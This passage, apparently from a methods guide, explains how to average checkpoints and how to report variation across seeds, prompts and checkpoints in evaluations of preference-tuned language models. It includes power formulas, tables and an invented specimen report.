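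mixed weights = (1 - alpha) × weights before + alpha × weights after

A smaller alpha preserved more of the earlier abilities but lowered the reward. At a given reward, this mixture kept more of those abilities than nearly every other method tested, including early stopping and penalizing changes to the weights. A refined version uses a different alpha for each group of layers.

This mixture can make a model look steadier by undoing part of the training. Comparisons should therefore measure whether the averaged model keeps the gains from preference tuning, as well as whether its scores vary less.

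Later work has used merging to improve finished models. Wang and colleagues cite as examples WARP (2024), which averages policies trained with rewards, and the technical report for Command A (2025), a commercial language model. The documentation for PaddlePaddle, a Chinese machine-learning framework, recommends merging to reduce the alignment tax. These examples show that merging is used in practice, but they don't show how often laboratories average nearby checkpoints from a preference-tuning run.

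### When averaging fails

Averaging can fail if the models' weights are too far apart. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is (w² - 1)². Two runs could settle at w = -1 and w = +1, where the loss is zero, but their average is w = 0, where the loss is 1, because a ridge separates the two minima. Nearby checkpoints from one run are less likely to have a ridge between them.

If a run has passed its peak, averaging its late checkpoints may not recover the lost gain. Take the overoptimization formula for PPO and assume that the weights move in a straight line, so that distance in weights is proportional to d. At 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times the peak distance, the policy keeps 85%, 74% and 61% of its maximum gain. Averaging these three checkpoints gives the policy at 1.8, with 74% of the gain. That is better than the last checkpoint but worse than the first, and stopping at the peak would have been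 better still. Under the same assumptions, mixing the last checkpoint equally with the starting model would give the policy at the peak. This may be one reason why such mixtures sometimes help, although real training paths curve.

When checkpoints are averaged, how far the weights have moved between them matters more than the number of steps. Widely spaced checkpoints bring in outdated weights, while very closely spaced ones share most of their noise, so averaging removes little of it. Earlier pretraining work that Yu and Choi discuss found that merging widely spaced checkpoints often caused a large drop in performance. Yet their own best SimPO merge covered 12,000 steps, more than 40% of the run. This probably worked because they trained only small added matrices, at a learning rate of one millionth, which kept the checkpoints' weights close together.

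LoRA represents each change to the weights as the product of two matrices, so averaging the two matrices separately across checkpoints does not give the average of the changes. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, the average of 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 is 5, but averaging the factors first gives 2 × 2 = 4. The difference is small for nearby checkpoints and grows as they get further apart.

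A developer can check whether two checkpoints are close enough to average by averaging their weights equally and computing the loss of the result on held-out pairs. If the averaged model's loss is clearly higher than that of both checkpoints, the loss probably rises between them. A model that passes this check may still write poor responses, so it needs its own win rate and safety tests, preferably on prompts that were not used to choose which checkpoints to average.

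## How should variation across checkpoints be reported?

A report on a preference-tuned model should give the selected checkpoint's score on prompts that were not used to select it, along with the final checkpoint's score. It should also state which source of variation each error bar measures. "52.4 ± 0.6" could describe the spread across ten checkpoints from one run, the spread across five runs with different seeds, or the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and each supports a different claim.

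### A protocol for choosing and testing

1. Before training, write down which steps will have a checkpoint, which score will choose among them, how to break ties and which stretch of training the average will cover. Adding checkpoints or moving the window after seeing the scores would give chance more influence over the results.
2. Divide the prompts into a validation set and a test set, and keep near-duplicates on the same side. Otherwise a checkpoint can carry its luck from one set to the other.
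3. Choose the checkpoint using only the validation set, separately for each seed. Because of selection optimism, the winner's validation score shouldn't serve as the result.
4. Record the chosen step and all the test settings before generating any test responses, so that the test scores can't influence the choice.
5. Test once, using the same prompts for the selected checkpoint, the last checkpoint and the competing method. If a bug forces a second test, publish both results. Scoring the window's other checkpoints on the test prompts is harmless at this stage, because the choice is already final.

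Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, gives an example of why the score should be chosen in advance. The book is one author's account of reinforcement learning with checkable answers on a small budget. In a comparison of four ways to stabilize training, a method called COMBO had the best validation accuracy at step 40, while GSPO, a relative of GRPO, reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. COMBO never completed the 100 steps. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could have called either method the best.

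Competing methods also need the same number of checkpoints and the same amount of tuning. Even with a separate test set, more attempts give more chances to find a good model. If the true quality of a method's settings has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 settings is 1.9 points better than the average one, an advantage that a baseline with a single setting doesn't get.

### What to publish

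- The test scores of the selected checkpoint and the last checkpoint
- The mean and standard deviation of the scores over the window, with the window's first and last steps
- The result for every seed, including runs that failed, with the mean and standard deviation
- The number of checkpoints and settings tried for each method
- The number of validation prompts, test prompts and responses per prompt
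- The judge's exact version and instructions, the comparison responses, and sampling settings such as temperature and maximum length

Comparing the selected checkpoint's score with the last checkpoint's shows how much selection gained, and comparing it with the window average shows whether the selected checkpoint is typical of that part of training. Failed runs matter because an average that excludes them describes the recipe only when it works. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, one run of a 3-billion-parameter model diverged, although training was otherwise stable.

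Individual seeds can also show a reversal that an average would hide. *Phantom Gains* (2026) studied models that train on their own answers. One method used the model's most common answer to each problem as the training target. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost the ability to solve 11. With the other two seeds, it gained 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24. The first seed had originally used a larger set of problems, but these counts cover the same 175 problems for all three seeds, so the choice of problems did not cause the reversal. The paper reported the spread across the three seeds and did not calculate a pooled p-value.

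Evaluation settings can change a result more than training does. One of Verma's 14-billion-parameter models scored 16.7 points above its base model when both always chose the most likely token, but 23.6 points below it when both wrote out their reasoning first. Verma therefore insists on evaluating the trained and base models with the same script.

### Which error bar answers which claim?

| Claim | What to repeat | Suitable error bar |
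|---|---|---|
| The judge gives consistent verdicts | The judging of the same responses | Standard deviation across repeats |
| This model beats that model on similar prompts | The prompts, with the same ones for both models | Standard error of the difference across prompts |
| Scores were steady late in this run | The checkpoints in a fixed window | Standard deviation across the window |
| This method beats that method | The whole training run and checkpoint selection | Standard error of the difference across seeds |

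The spread across checkpoints within a run can't substitute for the spread across seeds, because all the checkpoints in a run share its history. If an unlucky data order early in training lowers the win rate by 2 points, every later checkpoint may also be 2 points lower.

Treating checkpoints as independent runs can therefore produce false discoveries. Suppose two methods are equally good, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs and 1.1 points between checkpoints. A researcher trains each method once and averages the scores of ten checkpoints from each run. The spread between checkpoints alone would give a standard error of 0.5 points for the difference between the methods, but the true standard deviation of that difference is 1.9 points. Testing at the 5% level, the researcher would find a significant difference about 60% of the time.

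A training curve also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, since every point on it uses the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two reinforcement-learning runs on 500 software-engineering tasks. One run scored higher throughout training, but with one attempt per task the paired difference was only 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This is good evidence that the higher-scoring run produced better models for tasks of this kind, but not that its training method would do better again with new seeds.

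Reports should also state what their error bars represent. According to a conference checklist reproduced in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), authors should state which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. The Nepali study mixes different measures when it describes variation from seeds and from test items as the same size. It compares standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points across seeds with 95% intervals 1.7 to 2.0 points wide for the test items. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error from the test items is only 0.43 to 0.51 points, and the seeds contribute more variation.

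### How many seeds does a comparison need?

Suppose a researcher trains two methods with n seeds each, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of sigma across seeds. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of sigma × sqrt(2 / n). To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

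seeds per method = 15.7 × (sigma / difference)²

Verma uses this formula with a sigma of 5 points, his own figure for variation between runs. The second column below gives the results. The other columns show how many seeds would be enough if both methods used the same seeds and their scores were correlated.

| True difference | Independent seeds | Same seeds, correlation 0.5 | Same seeds, correlation 0.8 |
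|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 points | 44 | 22 | 9 |
| 2 points | 98 | 49 | 20 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds. Halving sigma cuts the number to a quarter, so a less variable recipe or test can save many training runs. With a sigma of 1.3 points, detecting a 2-point difference would take only 7 seeds per method. The formula gives a slightly low number when few seeds are needed, because the researcher also has to estimate sigma from those few runs.

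That estimate can be badly wrong. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, studied older reinforcement-learning methods that control simulated robots. They showed that if five trial runs happened to give too low an estimate of sigma, a researcher could plan 7 seeds where 17 were needed. They recommend doing at least 20 trial runs, which few developers of language models could afford, and using more seeds than the formula gives.

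They also compared two sets of five runs of the same program, each with different seeds, and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had reported a similar result after splitting ten runs with identical settings into two groups of five. It also warned against averaging only a method's best runs, as some published work had done.

### Pairing seeds and prompts

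Using the same seeds for both methods helps when a seed that raises one method's score tends to raise the other's, because subtracting the scores cancels the shared effect. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that if both methods vary equally, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 - r, where r is the correlation between their scores across seeds. The number of seeds needed for a given precision falls by the same factor. If r is zero, pairing doesn't reduce the variance, and if r is negative, it makes the comparison less precise.

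Sharma measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy whose agents learned tax and spending policies. The correlations may be different in preference tuning. Two variants of DPO can train on the same preference pairs in the same order, so they may share some random variation. DPO and PPO use random numbers for different purposes, so giving both the seed 42 may not produce a useful correlation between their results.

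Pairing prompts is easier, since it only requires testing both models on the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts. With one response per prompt and 80% power, it becomes

prompts = 7.85 × V / difference²

V is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' scores. If two equally good models receive opposite verdicts on 30% of prompts, V is 0.30. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 940 prompts, and a 2-point difference about 5,900. The 3,000 prompts in the earlier example of choosing between checkpoints would detect a 2-point difference only about half the time.

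Miller's example gives 969 questions for a 3-point difference, from which Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 for V. It assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, which makes V equal to 1/12 and reduces the answer to about 727. But it also assumes that sampling the answers adds no noise, so many real tests would need more than 1,000 questions.

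For tests with right-or-wrong answers, Wang suggests using the standard error of one model's score to approximate the standard error of the difference between two models. The two are usually close, as expected when the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Ten responses to each of 100 prompts give 100 independent units, not 1,000, so the researcher should average the ten scores for each prompt before calculating the standard error. The standard error should also account for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that this adjustment tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does such standard calculations for language-model tests.

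Publishing the verdict on every prompt lets other researchers make these paired comparisons and estimate sampling noise much more precisely. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five repeats, noise estimates computed separately for each question were about 500 times less variable than those computed from the five overall averages.

### A 36-question test that reordered the checkpoints

Verma trained a model to answer questions using a search engine, and its peak scores fell, as described earlier, when the test grew from about 36 questions per dataset to 500. He had at first chosen checkpoints with the smaller test. The larger test changed the order of some closely ranked neighbouring checkpoints, but the best of the five versions of the model remained the best.

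The table gives the 95% margins of error for a score near 50%, with Verma's advice on how to use each size of test. The third column shows the difference between two models that a paired test would detect 80% of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

| Questions | Margin for one score | Detectable difference | Verma's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points | 23.3 points | A rough check only |
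| 100 | ±9.8 points | 14.0 points | Coarse comparisons |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 6.3 points | Choosing checkpoints |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 4.4 points | Publishing small differences |

Verma says that 500 questions can reveal a 5-point gap between checkpoints. Under the same assumptions, they would reveal a gap of that size about 61% of the time and a 2-point gap 14% of the time. The 500 questions he recommends are a sensible minimum, but they are too few to reliably rank checkpoints that are close in quality.

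Using more questions doesn't remove the effect of differences in procedure either. In two of Verma's evaluations, each with 500 questions per dataset, the best version averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. This gap would be 2.7 standard errors even if each evaluation had only 500 questions in total, so chance probably doesn't explain it. He lists possible causes, including different question files, tool descriptions, answer-extraction rules and checkpoints, but has not found which is responsible. He therefore treats the ranking as supported and the absolute score as unresolved.

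The margins in the table come from arithmetic and also apply to win rates. The drop in peak scores and the 5-point sigma are one author's results from training with checkable answers, so they shouldn't be taken as estimates for preference tuning.

### When only one run is affordable

With one run per method, a researcher can still report the selected and last checkpoints, the window average and the standard error across prompts, but can't estimate the uncertainty from the seed. If sigma is 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so chance could plausibly explain any gap of less than about 14 points. If sigma is 1.3 points, that threshold falls to 3.6. Using more prompts would not lower either threshold.

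Some repetition may be possible with less compute. Repeating only the preference-tuning stage from the same supervised model shows how much that stage varies, but leaves out variation from the supervised stage. Several runs of a smaller model can give a rough estimate of sigma, though sigma may differ between models.

Verma accepts a single seed for quantities such as processing speed, where repeated measurements of the same model can limit the uncertainty, but not for a small gain in accuracy or a claim that training is stable. By the same standard, he withdrew his earlier claim that a 4-bit version matched the quality of a 16-bit one, because it was based on a single seed.

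The wording should match what the researcher repeated.

| With one run per method | Only with several seeds |
|---|---|
| "This model from method A had a higher win rate than this model from method B on 1,000 prompts." | "Method A produces better models than method B." |
| "Scores varied by less than 2 points over the last five checkpoints of this run." | "Method A gives consistent results." |
| "We found no clear difference between these two models." | "The methods differ by less than 1 point", if the whole interval lies within that limit |

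Even the standard error across prompts may be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its correct size, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument* also includes a useful check, which compares two sets of responses from the same model. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between them, its error bars are too narrow.

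### A specimen report

All the numbers in this example are invented.

We trained methods A and B for 2,000 steps with the same five seeds, starting from the same supervised model. Before these runs, we tried four settings for each method on a separate seed and chose the best one. We saved ten checkpoints per run, one every 200 steps, and no run failed. For each run, we chose the checkpoint with the highest win rate on 500 validation prompts, then tested it once on 1,000 other prompts.

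| Test result, averaged over five seeds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of selected checkpoint | 53.1% | 50.9% |
| Win rate of last checkpoint | 52.6% | 49.8% |
| Mean win rate, steps 1,200 to 2,000 | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Standard deviation within that window | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard deviation of selected checkpoints across seeds | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |

The selected checkpoints' win rates for seeds 1 to 5 were 54.0, 51.9, 53.6, 52.2 and 53.8 for A, and 51.2, 50.6, 52.3, 48.9 and 51.5 for B. A led by an average of 2.2 points. The 95% interval for this lead was 1.1 to 3.3 points across paired seeds, with the prompts held fixed, and 0.4 to 4.0 points across prompts, with the trained models held fixed.

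Each model wrote one response per prompt at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. One fixed version of the judge, run at temperature 0, compared each response with the supervised model's response in both orders. We publish the judge's instructions and every verdict. With this starting model, dataset and judge, method A produced models with a higher average win rate than method B.
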